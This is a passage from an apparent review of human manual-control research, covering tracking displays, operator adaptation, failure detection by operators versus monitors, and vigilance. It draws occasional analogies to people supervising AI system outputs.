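With position control, the gain around the loop stays finite even for very slow movements. If the gain is 4, the output of a person who responds only to the error moves four fifths as far from the centre as the target does. She can make up for this by acting as if the target were 1.25 times as far from the centre as it is, but not with a compensatory display, because she doesn't know where the target is. In Elkind's data, the output's swing with the compensatory display mostly stayed below the target's, even for slow movements, while with the pursuit display it came closer to the full swing.

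For the other two controlled elements, one can calculate $1 + 1/L$ from the average feedback that Pool and colleagues measured when only a disturbance moved the output. With speed control and a reference of 1 rad/s, its size is 1.0, so no stretching is needed. With acceleration control, its size is about 0.8. A person who responded only to the error would then make the output swing about a quarter wider than the target, and aiming short of the target prevents this.

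The lead in $1 + 1/L$ matters as well as the size. With speed control in the example, the lead is 0.34 seconds, so the person should aim at where the target will be a third of a second from now. A pursuit display doesn't show this position, so she has to extrapolate from the target's current speed. Extrapolating 0.34 seconds ahead misses by at most 6 per cent of the target's furthest distance from the centre for a sine wave of 1 rad/s, and by at most 88 per cent for one of 4 rad/s. This may be why people in Elkind's experiments predicted the slow parts of a mixed reference well and the fast parts badly.

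With a preview display, the person can pick the aim point on the visible path instead of extrapolating, and this can require only a short preview. In the speed-control example, half a second of visible path would include the aim point, and showing several more seconds would not change the calculation. More preview may still help in other ways, such as by letting people plan for a sharp turn.

### From steering to supervising

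Much of the benefit of seeing the reference came from reduced lag, because operators could watch the target move and, with practice, predict it. Someone reviewing finished outputs has no such lag to reduce, so the large improvements in Elkind's table are a poor guide to how much a visible specification would help them.

The references in these comparisons also moved constantly. If the target stands still, the error is the output's distance from a fixed point, and the two displays show the same information. Drop and colleagues' simulations approach this case when the disturbance is much stronger than the target's movement, and the benefit of feedforward then falls to almost nothing. A specification for an AI system usually stays fixed while the outputs vary, which in tracking is the situation where a pursuit display helps least.

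Reviewers need the specification for a different reason: a checking tool can be wrong. These experiments don't test what happens when the tool is wrong, because a compensatory display in the laboratory always shows the exact error, which an electronic circuit computes by subtracting one voltage from another.

Someone monitoring a running system is more like these participants, since she also watches movements in real time. But the participants didn't have to report faults. The controlled element worked normally throughout each run, and the scores measured how accurately people steered.

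The experiments had one, three, five, six and twelve participants. These samples may be enough to describe how a skilled operator steers, particularly in position control, where different laboratories agree, but they are too small to show much about how much people differ. Most participants had long experience of tracking or practised until their scores stopped improving. Such a plateau is somewhat artificial, because Willems, Pool and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Human Skill Development in Manual Ramp-Tracking Tasks*, found that people following ramps kept learning throughout the experiment.

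The runs lasted 1 to 5 minutes, with rests in between, and the experimenters told participants to keep the error small at all times. In the Delft experiments, participants saw their score after every run. A supervisor may watch for hours with other work to do, and often nobody tells her how well she is doing. If a practised pilot sometimes did not use the reference in a 4-minute task with nothing else to look at, we can't safely assume that a supervisor will use it.

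## How operators change their behaviour over time

A model with constant parameters describes an operator's average behaviour over a run, but real operators change what they do in at least four ways. *Learning* is improvement with practice, over trials or days. *Adaptation* is a response to a change in the controlled element, and can happen within a run. A *situation-dependent strategy* is a regular difference in behaviour between situations, such as responding less to an error when the target is near the edge of the screen. A *lapse of attention* is a period when the operator stops responding although nothing in the task has changed.

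Averaging over a run hides these differences. If an operator's average gain is 20 per cent lower than in the previous run, she may have adapted to a more sensitive controlled element partway through, learned that some errors aren't worth correcting, or stopped watching for a fifth of the run. Only the inattention would worry someone who depends on her.

### The same error near the centre and near the edge

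With a pursuit display, the target has to stay on the screen, so experimenters scale its movement to fit. Mulder and colleagues argued in 2019 that skilled operators will learn this and use it. Suppose the operator's cross is 1 centimetre left of the target circle. If the circle is near the right edge, it will probably turn back and close the gap, so the operator doesn't need to push the cross further right. If the circle is near the centre, it is as likely to move away as to come closer, so she has to close the gap herself.

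Mulder and colleagues predicted that the reference gain $K_f$ in the aim-point model would be close to 1 while the target is near the centre and much lower near the edges. Researchers had not yet found such variations in their data. A fit to the whole run gives a single value of $K_f$, which mostly reflects behaviour near the centre because the target spends most of its time there. The different behaviour near the edges is counted as part of the remnant. Mulder and colleagues left open whether operators would adjust $K_f$ continuously or switch between a few modes.

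How much an operator can gain from the edge depends on the speed of the target. Take a random target that is equally strong at all frequencies up to its bandwidth, with positions that follow a bell curve. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between its position now and half a second from now. If the target is $a$ standard deviations right of the centre, the chance that it will be further left half a second later is

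$$\Phi\left(a\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For three bandwidths this gives:

| Position of the target (standard deviations right of centre) | 1.5 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s | 4.0 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| 2 | 67% | 77% | 89% |

The edge is only a weak hint with the slow target, but a fairly reliable one with the fast target. (An operator also sees which way the circle is moving, so she often has better information than this.)

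The Delft group looked for the strategy by reanalysing 405 two-minute runs in *Probabilistic Perspective on Compensatory, Pursuit and Preview Manual Control* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2022). In these runs, nine trained people had used acceleration control to follow targets of these three bandwidths with compensatory, pursuit and preview displays. The group sorted every moment by the target's position and compared the errors in each region.

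With the pursuit display, errors averaged about zero while the target was near the centre. When the target was more than two standard deviations (about 2.5 centimetres) from the centre, people on average kept the cross closer to the centre than the target was. This inward shift grew with the target's bandwidth. It was much smaller with the preview display, which showed the next 2 seconds of the target's path. With the compensatory display, people also stayed on the inner side of the fastest target, but they overshot the slowest one. They couldn't have done either deliberately, because they didn't see where the target was.

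The pursuit results are less convincing evidence for the predicted strategy than Mulder and colleagues claim, because an operator without that strategy would produce a similar shift just by being late. A target at an extreme was usually closer to the centre a moment earlier, so a cross that trails it will be on the inner side. Someone who copied the 4 rad/s target perfectly but 0.3 seconds late would be, on average, about 0.7 centimetres inside it when it was more than two standard deviations from the centre. For the 1.5 rad/s target, the figure is 0.1 centimetres. Lateness would also explain why the shift grows with bandwidth and nearly disappears with preview. A constant $K_f$ below 1 would also shift the cross inward, and the fitted $K_f$ for the pursuit display fell from about 0.75 to 0.55 as the bandwidth rose.

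The size of the shift at different distances from the centre could separate the explanations. The average error grows in proportion to the target's distance from the centre if the operator's parameters are constant, but would grow faster if $K_f$ fell near the edge. Mulder and colleagues suggest two other tests: fitting a model in which $K_f$ depends on the target's position, and checking whether people move the stick less near the edges than a constant model predicts. Data for all these tests are limited, because each extreme region contains about 2 per cent of the samples, or roughly two minutes of tracking per condition. The constant model also already explains most of the stick movements.

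A person who is only monitoring could use the same reasoning, whether or not operators do, because it doesn't require a control stick. A gap between the output and the reference that will probably close by itself is weaker evidence of a fault than an equal gap that won't, and the monitor can tell them apart only if the display shows the reference.

### Practice and feedforward

An operator who uses feedforward has to learn the inverse of the controlled element, which takes practice. Seyyed Mousavi, Matveeva and colleagues, in *The Impact of Command-Following Task on Human-in-the-Loop Control Behavior*, followed this learning in 44 people, who each did 40 one-minute trials with a pursuit display over a week.

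For slow movements, the controlled element's output roughly copied the stick. For the fastest movements in the reference, which had a 2-second cycle, the output moved only about a quarter as far as the stick and lagged it by 125 degrees. To follow these movements perfectly, a person would have to move the stick almost four times as far as the reference and 0.7 seconds ahead of it, which is possible only if she can predict the reference.

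Seyyed Mousavi and colleagues therefore varied how predictable it was. One reference was a *chirp*, a sine wave that speeds up steadily. The others were mixtures of 30 sine waves. The four groups had eleven people each, and the table gives the average delay in their feedforward response, in milliseconds:

| Group | Trials 1–20 | Trials 21–40 | Delay in trials 1–5 | Trials 16–20 | Trials 21–25 | Trials 36–40 |
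|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chirp | Chirp | 118 | 22 | 15 | 10 |
| 2 | One mixture, repeated | Same mixture | 292 | 119 | 94 | 43 |
| 3 | Chirp | Group 2's mixture | 98 | 37 | 114 | 36 |
| 4 | A new mixture every trial | Group 2's mixture | 350 | 350 | 299 | 147 |

The delay shrank whenever the reference repeated, but not when it kept changing. The feedforward followed the same pattern. In group 2, its average distance from the ideal inverse fell from 1.46 in the first five trials to 0.59 in the last five, while in group 4 it stayed at about 2 for the first 20 trials. The delay in responding to the error showed no consistent trend in any group, averaging between 213 and 277 milliseconds.

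Group 4 had practised with the controlled element for 20 trials before their reference began to repeat, yet their feedforward delay over the next five trials was about the same as that of group 2's beginners, 299 against 292 milliseconds. Their feedforward was only slightly closer to the inverse, at a distance of 1.34 against 1.46. Group 3 had practised on the chirp, and began the mixture with a delay of 114 milliseconds and a distance of 0.76. So practice with the controlled element seems to have helped feedforward only if people could predict the reference during that practice.

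Group 4's average error fell by 31 per cent over the first 20 trials, with no significant change after the tenth. Seyyed Mousavi and colleagues attribute the fall to a stronger response to the error.

These estimates assume that the feedback and feedforward responses each have a simple mathematical form. The experiment had no separate disturbance, so the researchers could not use different frequencies to tell the two responses apart. Instead, they searched for the pair that best reproduced the output. If the real responses are more complicated, some feedback may be mistaken for feedforward. However, the tracking errors support the same conclusion. Most of the improvement in groups 1 and 2 came from better timing, and group 4's timing stayed poor as long as its reference kept changing.

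A person who instructs an AI system from a new specification each week is in some ways more like group 4 than group 2, but unlike group 4, she gets a preview from the written specification.

### When the controlled element changes during a run

When the controlled element changes, an operator has to stop responding in a way that worked a moment ago. Patel (2024), in *Pilot's Detection of Change in Aircraft Dynamics*, traces experiments on this back to 1964, when Young and colleagues changed the gain and polarity of a position control while people tracked with either display. (After a change of polarity, pushing the stick left moves the output right.) They divided the operator's response into three stages: *detecting* that something has changed, *identifying* what the system now does, and *adjusting* by reducing the error that has built up. McDonnell in 1966 and Miller and Elkind in 1967 also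 studied sudden changes. McDonnell measured the detection stage separately by asking operators to press a button on the stick when they recognised a change.

Several recent experiments switch from roughly speed control to roughly acceleration control. After a stick movement, the output takes about a sixth of a second to pick up speed before the change and about 5 seconds after it. Patel lists the settings that van Grootheest and colleagues used to simulate a pilot before and after this change. The adapted pilot responds slightly less to the size of the error and more than twice as strongly to how fast the error changes. The first and last rows of the table give the resulting crossover frequencies and phase margins. The middle row, calculated from the same settings, is for a pilot who has not yet adapted.

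| | Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Phase margin | Error relative to the reference at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1.5 | 77° | 0.8 |
| After it, not yet adapted | 1.8 | 6° | 9 |
| After it, adapted | 2.8 | 23° | 2.5 |

If an operator keeps responding in the old way, the loop is on the verge of oscillation, with errors of up to nine times the reference at a cycle of about 3.4 seconds. The oscillation takes several cycles to build up, so an operator who adapts within a few seconds will see much less of it. This is one way steering makes a fault easier to notice, because the operator's corrections no longer suit the system and amplify the error.

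Real pilots change in the direction these settings suggest. Zaal had nine general aviation pilots control roll and pitch together while one axis underwent this change, either suddenly or over about 12 seconds. Patel reports that the pilots lowered their gain and added lead. They also tracked somewhat worse in the unchanged axis. In an older study, Weir and colleagues found that people tracked better after a failure if it had altered the effective controlled element less, which is an argument for designing aircraft to degrade gracefully.

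Only some models of adaptation include a separate detection stage. The simulated operator of Tohidi and Yildiz doesn't have one. It continually compares the actual output with the output that the crossover model would produce, and adjusts each parameter at a rate proportional to the difference times the signal that the parameter acts on. It therefore adapts continuously, and faster when the difference is large. Terenzi and colleagues tested a model of the same family on ten people who used a pursuit display. According to Patel, the model approximated their adaptation when the feedback response had to change a lot, but did poorly when acceleration control changed to speed control.

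People in these experiments had reason to expect a change. Tohidi and Yildiz's students, for example, had a 200-second warm-up in which the controlled element changed three times. Someone whose system has behaved the same way for months has no such warning and may take longer to adjust.

The effect of the display on adaptation is hard to judge from this work. McDonnell, Zaal, and Tohidi and Yildiz used compensatory displays and Terenzi and colleagues used a pursuit display, but their tasks also differed in other ways. Patel's experiment is more useful because it used both displays and varied how fast speed control turned into acceleration control. Patel built a model that predicts when operators will detect the change. The model identifies periods of low phase margin, and Patel assumed that people report a change when the error in such a period becomes unusual for them. The model was 89 per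 cent accurate for the compensatory display and 81 per cent accurate for the pursuit display.

These percentages measure the model's performance rather than people's, so they don't show that people detect changes better with a compensatory display. The lower figure for the pursuit display may mean that people using it also rely on something the model leaves out, such as how the cross responds to the stick. In the experiment, the size of the error predicted people's reports better than its speed did at every rate of change, although Patel's simulations had pointed to speed as the signal people use.

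### Estimating behaviour while it changes

All of this requires measuring a person's response while it changes. The simplest method is a *sliding window*, in which researchers fit a model to the last few seconds of data, move the window along and refit the model. A short window follows changes quickly but contains little data, so the estimates are noisy.

Suppose an operator's stick movement is $u = Ke + n$, with a true gain $K$ of 1 and a remnant $n$ half as large as the error $e$, and each second of tracking provides four independent samples. The standard error of the estimated gain is then 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of samples. The last column of the table shows the expected estimate just after a 3-second lapse in which the operator did nothing.

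| Window | Standard error of the gain | Time to register half of a sudden change | Estimated gain just after the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.18 | 1 s | 0 |
| 5 s | 0.11 | 2.5 s | 0.40 |
| 20 s | 0.06 | 10 s | 0.85 |
| 60 s | 0.03 | 30 s | 0.95 |

A complete lapse looks like a slight drop in gain with a 20-second window. A 2-second window makes the lapse obvious, but it also makes random errors of 20 or 30 per cent common.

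A Kalman filter avoids the hard edge of the window. Here it estimates the operator's gain, which researchers assume wanders slowly, and corrects the estimate after each sample:

$$\hat{K} \leftarrow \hat{K} + g\,(u - \hat{K}e)$$

A larger $g$ makes the estimate faster but noisier. Van Grootheest and colleagues used a related method that predicts the next stick position from the last few stick positions and errors. It gives older data less weight by multiplying the weight by a constant *forgetting factor* with each new sample. At 100 samples per second, a factor of 0.99 gives an effective memory of about 1 second, and 0.999 gives about 10 seconds. In simulations, the method worked if they tuned this factor well.

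Researchers can escape part of the trade-off if they know what kind of change to expect. For a single change in the controlled element, Zaal and Sweet assumed that each of the pilot's parameters moves from an old value $P_1$ to a new value $P_2$ along an S-shaped curve:

$$P(t) = P_1 + \frac{P_2 - P_1}{1 + e^{-G(t-M)}}$$

Here $M$ is the midpoint of the change and $G$ sets its speed. The middle 90 per cent of the change takes $5.9/G$ seconds. The fit uses the whole run to estimate a few numbers, so the remnant affects it less. However, the fitted curve will be S-shaped even if the person overshoots, hesitates or changes twice.

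A *parameter-varying model* suits situation-dependent strategies. It makes a parameter depend on something measurable, such as the target's distance from the centre, so every visit to the edge contributes to the same estimate. For learning, researchers can fit each trial separately, as Seyyed Mousavi and colleagues did. Lapses are the hardest to measure because they follow no schedule and don't depend on anything the experimenter records, so only the general methods apply to them, with the full trade-off.

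Detecting a change in an operator's behaviour also requires a baseline. Plaetinck and colleagues tried two baselines on eight skilled operators who experienced a sudden loss of stability. Patel reports that comparing an operator's response to the error's speed with data from runs without a change worked better than comparing it with a moving average of its recent values. A moving average gradually absorbs the change it should reveal, much as a person monitoring a system can come to accept faulty behaviour as normal.

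These methods all need the continuous signal from a control stick, which a person who is only monitoring doesn't produce. If she catches 16 of 20 faults, the standard error of her hit rate is 9 percentage points, so even a fall from 80 to 65 per cent between two sets of 20 faults could easily be chance. To measure how monitoring changes over time, experimenters have to plant far more faults than a working system would produce, or test many people.

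## Experiments on detecting failures while watching or steering

Only a few experimenters have planted faults in a running system and compared people who steered it with people who watched it. The first two comparisons had conflicting results, and much of the later work was designed to find out why.

### Two opposite results

Young used a compensatory display. While people tracked, he suddenly changed the controlled element's gain or type, for example from speed to acceleration control. His monitors watched the display of another person who was tracking. According to Wickens and Kessel, the monitors took two to five times as long as the operators to detect the changes. In 1969 Young concluded that people are more sensitive to faults when they are steering.

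Ephrath and Curry came to the opposite conclusion in 1977. In the design Gawron describes, 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no outside view. They steered everything, left everything to the autopilot, or steered only one axis (sideways or up and down). The wind ranged from calm to a tailwind gusting to 30 knots. The pilots took longer to notice a failure in an axis they were steering themselves, and they missed some of these failures. They noticed every failure in an axis the autopilot controlled.

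Ephrath and Curry measured workload by how quickly the pilots reacted to an unrelated signal. According to the abstract of *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, workload was lowest for pilots who only monitored and highest for pilots who steered. Gawron's review mistakenly reports the reverse. Steering may leave a pilot less attention for faults, but detection times did not rise steadily with workload, so Ephrath and Curry concluded that steering also had a separate effect on detection.

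The two experiments differed in several ways that might matter. Young's participants had one simple tracking task, while Ephrath's pilots had to manage a whole landing. Young changed how the controlled element responded, whereas Ephrath's faults gradually pushed the aircraft off its path. Young's monitors watched a person, who adapted to the fault and so made it less visible, while the pilots watched an autopilot that did not adapt.

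### Five students and a pursuit display

Wickens and Kessel wanted to know whether workload explained the contradiction. Five student pilots used a two-dimensional pursuit display with a target and a cursor. The target followed a partly predictable path, and a separate disturbance moved the cursor. Normally, the stick mostly set the cursor's speed. In a failure, it suddenly set almost only the cursor's acceleration. The computer introduced failures only while the error was small, because at larger errors the cursor could have jumped and revealed the failure.

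Each trial lasted 150 seconds and contained four to six failures. A student who noticed a failure pulled a trigger, and the system gradually returned to normal. If he didn't react, it returned to normal after 6 seconds.

All five students took both roles. As monitors, they watched a simulated autopilot that responded to the error with a fixed gain and a delay. Wickens and Kessel set the delay separately for each student so that the autopilot tracked as accurately as he did. In some trials, the students also did an easy or hard version of a second task, in which they had to keep an unstable mark centred with the other hand.

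The averages below come from the five students' individual results. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of 6-second intervals without a failure.

| Condition | Operators: failures caught | Operators: false alarms | Monitors: failures caught | Monitors: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 48% | 12% | 69% | 14% |
| Easy second task | 40% | 12% | 64% | 13% |
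| Hard second task | 35% | 11% | 52% | 18% |

All five students reported failures sooner when steering, but they caught fewer of them. Their average reporting times, which Wickens and Kessel plot on an axis from about 2 to 4 seconds, differed clearly between steering and monitoring (p < 0.001). Wickens and Kessel call the students "only slightly less accurate" when steering, which seems too generous. Without the second task, $d'$ averages 1.2 for steering and 1.7 for monitoring, and four of the five students had a higher value when monitoring. Their higher detection rate when monitoring was therefore not due only to being readier to pull the trigger.

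The difference in speed can be misleading, because an average detection time includes only the failures people caught. Suppose that operators and monitors both notice the same 40 obvious failures after 2 seconds, and the monitors also notice 20 subtle ones after 5 seconds. The monitors' average is then 3 seconds and the operators' is 2, even though the monitors were just as fast on the failures both groups caught.

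Wickens and Kessel have better evidence that operators had a real early advantage. They plotted the share of failures that people had caught by each moment. The operators' curve rose steeply for a little over a second after the failure and then flattened. The monitors' curve rose more evenly, and faster than the later part of the operators' curve. So operators seem to have had extra evidence at the start that soon ran out.

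The second task reduced detection in both roles by similar amounts. When the second task became harder, the students tracked worse, but the effect on detection was less consistent. In an earlier conference paper on three students, Wickens and Kessel had concluded that the operators' advantage grew as the load increased. This effect disappeared with five students, which shows how much the results of such small experiments can depend on a few people. A journal version appeared in 1979.

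### Steering first, then watching

Alternating between roles may have hidden part of the difference, since the students could use what they learned about the system while steering when it was their turn to monitor. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, therefore had eighteen people each either steer or monitor the same kind of pursuit display. Those who steered were now both faster and more accurate at detecting failures than those who monitored.

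The conference report by Kessel and Wickens gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. It had three groups of six men, and each man took part in two three-day sessions. One group steered in the first session and monitored in the second. Another group did the reverse, and a control group monitored in both.

Kessel and Wickens combined accuracy and speed in one score, in which each extra second lowered the score as much as a drop in accuracy of one fifth of the distance between guessing and perfect accuracy. On this score, the advantage of steering was about five times as large as in the 1977 experiment. The monitors did about as well as before, so the advantage grew because the operators did better. Kessel and Wickens think the students who alternated had picked up visual habits while monitoring and relied on them too much while steering.

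People who had steered first were better at monitoring than people who were monitoring for the first time (p < 0.05). The control group did not benefit from its earlier monitoring session. People who had monitored first initially steered better than beginners, but the difference was gone by the next day and was not statistically significant overall.

This is moderately good evidence that the skill transfers in only one direction, but the main test compared the former operators with beginners, not with the control group, which had as much experience of the experiment. With six people in each group, a small benefit from monitoring could also have gone unnoticed.

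A study of ship systems by Kerstholt and Passenier points in a similar direction, though it tested diagnosis rather than detection. Thirty maritime students used a system that either diagnosed faults automatically or first asked them to enter the relevant values. Gawron reports that both versions gave the same advice, but students with the automatic version took more wrong actions. After losing the support, students who had entered the values worked in a more structured way.

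If this applies to AI outputs, a reviewer who has written shipping programs might check them better than one who has only checked them. Neither experiment tested anything like this, and a reviewer can learn a lot about a text by reading it, whereas someone who only monitors a control system can't try out the stick.

### What explains the contradiction

The extra evidence that operators had in the first second may have been the feeling of their own hands moving. As the students in the 1977 experiment adapted to a failure, they began moving the stick faster before they reported the failure. They reported failures sooner when the error was larger 1.2 seconds after the failure and, to a lesser extent, when the stick was moving faster 0.6 seconds after it.

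An experiment that Wickens and Kessel published in 1980 also fits this explanation. Monitors got worse at detecting failures when they also did mental arithmetic, but not when they did a second tracking task. The tracking task did make operators worse, so operators seem to rely partly on the processes that control movement. However, Kessel and Wickens had also compared a stick that moved freely with one that resisted movement with a force of 520 grams. They expected people to detect fewer failures with the free-moving stick, but people did not. A person can still feel where her hand is with a free-moving stick, so this result is stronger evidence against a role for the feeling of force than against a role for the feeling of movement.

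The former operators in the transfer experiment did better than beginners even though they no longer steered while monitoring, so feeling the stick cannot be the whole explanation. They must have learned something about how the system behaves. Kessel and Wickens (1982) suggest that they relied on different perceptual cues from monitors who had never steered.

Workload explains less than Ephrath and Curry's results might suggest. If it were the main reason pilots missed faults while steering, a second task should have reduced the lead in detection speed of operators who steered, but it did not. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that steering helps if it provides useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them, and otherwise only adds work. Gawron concludes in a review that this fits the results, since detection was better with steering in simple tracking and with monitoring in landings.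 But the landings also had different faults, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workload.

A later comparison by Parasuraman and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern well. People did several tasks at once, including tracking and fuel management. They caught 70 per cent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task themselves, but less than 40 per cent when they monitored automation that did it. Detection in that study also depended on how reliable the automation was, which the section on long watches covers.

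Wickens and Kessel attribute the contradiction mainly to the kind of failure. An operator has to move the stick differently after a switch to acceleration control, but she can correct a gradual drift off the flight path in her usual way, so in that case she learns little from the feel of the stick.

Whether the watched controller adapts probably matters too. The autopilot in the 1977 experiment responded to the error but not to how fast the error was changing. After the switch, a controller of this kind is unstable at any gain if its delay is more than about 0.11 seconds. Wickens and Kessel don't state the delays they used, but they were probably longer than this because the autopilot was matched to human performance. The cursor would then have swung more and more widely until the failure ended, giving the monitor growing evidence of the failure. Young's monitors saw less evidence because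 the person they watched corrected the error. This could explain why their disadvantage was so large, but no one in this series of experiments varied adaptation alone.

The two lines of work also used different displays. Young's was compensatory, while Wickens and Kessel's was a pursuit display, which shows the reference separately. Operators detected failures faster than monitors with both displays, so seeing the reference separately did not eliminate the monitors' disadvantage. The experiments do not show whether it reduced that disadvantage, because none gave monitors the same failures on both displays.

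### Dead autopilots and slow drifts

How well a monitor detects a failure also depends on what the failure looks like. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) had 18 airline pilots fly 702 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In some approaches, the autopilot stopped responding in one axis, which Vreuls and colleagues call a *passive* failure. In others, it slowly moved the control column or wheel the wrong way.

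The pilots missed 39 of the 216 passive failures but only 5 of the 216 slow drifts. These totals combine three levels of warning. At the lowest level, the pilots had only the flags on their instruments, which didn't indicate autopilot failures. The next level added a general caution light, and the highest also added a panel naming the failed part.

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Average response time | Height lost | Slow drifts missed | Average response time | Height lost |
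|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 21 of 72 | 15.7 s | 146 ft | 2 of 72 | 7.2 s | 68 ft |
| With caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.3 s | 144 ft | 2 of 72 | 6.8 s | 70 ft |
| With caution light and panel | 2 of 72 | 8.4 s | 80 ft | 1 of 72 | 7.2 s | 68 ft |

The failures happened at heights of 450 to 100 feet, so losing 146 feet was serious. When an autopilot stops responding, the aircraft at first continues as before, and error builds up only when it needs a correction. A monitor who sees a steady output can't tell a working controller from a failed one until the reference or the wind changes. A slow drift, by contrast, moves the controls in front of the pilot.

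The caution light helped little. It came on 5 seconds after a failure, but the pilots needed about 9 more seconds to work out what was wrong and respond to a passive failure, compared with about 3 with the panel. With the light, missed passive failures fell from 21 to 16, while false alarms rose from 2 to 4 and wrong responses from 3 to 4. Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the pilots were guessing more, which would mean a lower criterion rather than higher sensitivity, but these numbers are too small to settle it. Like a pilot with only the caution light, a reviewer who knows only that a program meets 37 of 40 rules still has to work out what is wrong.

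All the pilots flew first with flags only, so practice may account for some of the improvement in the later conditions. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the light and the panel, because the order of those two alternated from pilot to pilot. Vreuls and colleagues also note that the pilots must have realised very early that every approach would include a fault.

The same experiment appears to support Ephrath and Curry, but the order of the faults may explain its result. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that steering even one axis made pilots worse at detecting faults than monitoring a fully automatic approach. The pilots took over an axis only after it had failed, so any instrument fault while they were steering was the second fault of that approach, whereas a fault during automatic flight was the first. The first fault may have distracted them, or they may not have expected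 another.

Later simulator studies also found that inconspicuous faults take much longer to notice. Gawron describes one by Beringer and Harris in which 24 pilots took 1.1 to 4.9 seconds to respond to a rapid, uncommanded roll and 12.7 to 263 seconds to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator, which shows the aircraft's tilt. These differences are far larger than any between operators and monitors in the tracking experiments, so comparisons of the two roles are of little use unless both face the same failures.

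### Letting the monitor feel the command

Unlike operators, monitors usually don't know which command was given, so an obvious remedy is to show it to them. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested this with ten people, who had to recognise a controller's goal rather than detect a fault.

An experimenter kept a cursor on a single target using a joystick that set the cursor's speed. The participant sat behind a barrier at a second joystick and saw the same cursor, but with three moving targets in green, yellow and pink. Each followed its own random-looking path. The experimenter's target followed one of these paths and occasionally switched to another, always when the two paths nearly crossed. The participant had to press a key to show which of the three targets the experimenter was following.

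In each 90-second trial, the command was *hidden*, *seen* or *felt*. When it was hidden, the participant's joystick stood still. When it was seen, a bar connected the two joysticks, so she could watch hers move. When it was felt, she also rested her hand on her joystick and let it move her hand back and forth.

Gilbert and colleagues expected the command to help because of a simple calculation. Suppose that the controller follows the crossover model, so that its command $u$ is the error from $\tau$ seconds earlier, multiplied by a gain $K_p$. If $r$ is the reference and $y$ is the output, then

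$$u(t) = K_p\,[\,r(t-\tau) - y(t-\tau)\,]$$

A monitor who can't use the command has to take the output itself as her estimate of the reference, and this works only if the controller is tracking well. If she has the command, she can divide it by $K_p$ to recover the recent error, and add this to the output:

$$\hat{r}(t) = \frac{u(t)}{K_p} + y(t)$$

With no delay, this would equal the reference exactly. In a simulation with a crossover frequency of 4.3 rad/s and a delay of 0.14 seconds, the typical error of the estimate fell by 30 per cent, from 0.66 to 0.46.

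With the simulation's delay, adding the command makes the estimate much better for slow movements but worse above about 7.5 rad/s. This is because it changes the estimate's error by the same factor as delayed feedforward changes an operator's tracking error. The monitor also needs to know the controller's gain. If she thinks it is half its real value, she adds twice the recent error, and her estimate is no better than the output alone, even for slow movements.

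In the results table, accuracy is the share of the trial during which the participant's choice was correct. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33 per cent.

| Command | Accuracy | Delay in choosing | Experimenter's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 87% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Seen | 85% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

Only the difference in accuracy between the seen and felt conditions was statistically significant, at about 3 seconds of a 90-second trial. The difference between the hidden and felt conditions was about 1.5 seconds, and the experiment does not establish that feeling the command was better than having no command at all. Participants did say that feeling it made them more confident. Several said that when they could only see the joystick moving, they ignored it or found it distracting.

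The experimenter steered more accurately when the joysticks were separate, probably because the bar added weight and the participant's hand added resistance. The participants' results correlated strongly with this accuracy (0.87), so the hidden condition had an advantage. Feeling the command may therefore help more than the averages indicate. The seen condition may also have come last partly because the experimenter tracked worst in it.

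The training may also have favoured the felt condition. Everyone practised steering, and practised the task with the command hidden and with the command felt, but nobody practised using a joystick that they could only see.

The result is also difficult to interpret because the joystick set the cursor's speed and nothing else moved the cursor, so the command was visible on the screen as the cursor's speed. In principle, a monitor could have made the same estimate without seeing or feeling the joystick. The experiment therefore tested whether people use this information more easily when they receive it through the hand, not what they could do with information they would otherwise lack.

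The command would add information if gusts moved the cursor or the controlled element failed. If the joystick moves and the cursor does not respond as usual, a monitor who knows the command has direct evidence of a fault. Gilbert and colleagues did not include such faults. They plan to replace the experimenter with a motor, which would at least keep the controller's performance constant.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, also used touch to inform people monitoring vehicles. Eighteen people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. They used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where the threats were, or both. They rated their situational awareness higher with the vest than with the cameras alone, and did not report a higher workload.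 For the drone, the average awareness rating was 16.0 with the cameras alone and 21.5 with the vest alone and the screens off.

The vest did a different job from the joystick in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment. The simulation sent the wearer the threats' true locations, so the vest worked like a warning system that is never wrong. A sound also announced every encounter, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. Wang and colleagues' comparison relies on people's ratings of their own awareness, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such ratings followed confidence more closely than knowledge. Nobody steered in the vest experiment, so it can't show whether the vest would make up for what people lose when they monitor instead of steer.

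## Experiments on long watches and reliable automation

The students in Wickens and Kessel's experiment had four to six failures to find in every 150-second trial, but a person supervising a working system may wait hours for one. Research on such waits began in the Second World War. British airmen searching the Bay of Biscay by radar missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on, although they were well trained and had strong reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

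### The clock test

Mackworth published his first results in 1948. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes his apparatus as a blank clock face with a black pointer. The pointer jumped 0.3 inches along the edge once a second, but occasionally jumped 0.6 inches instead. People watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump.

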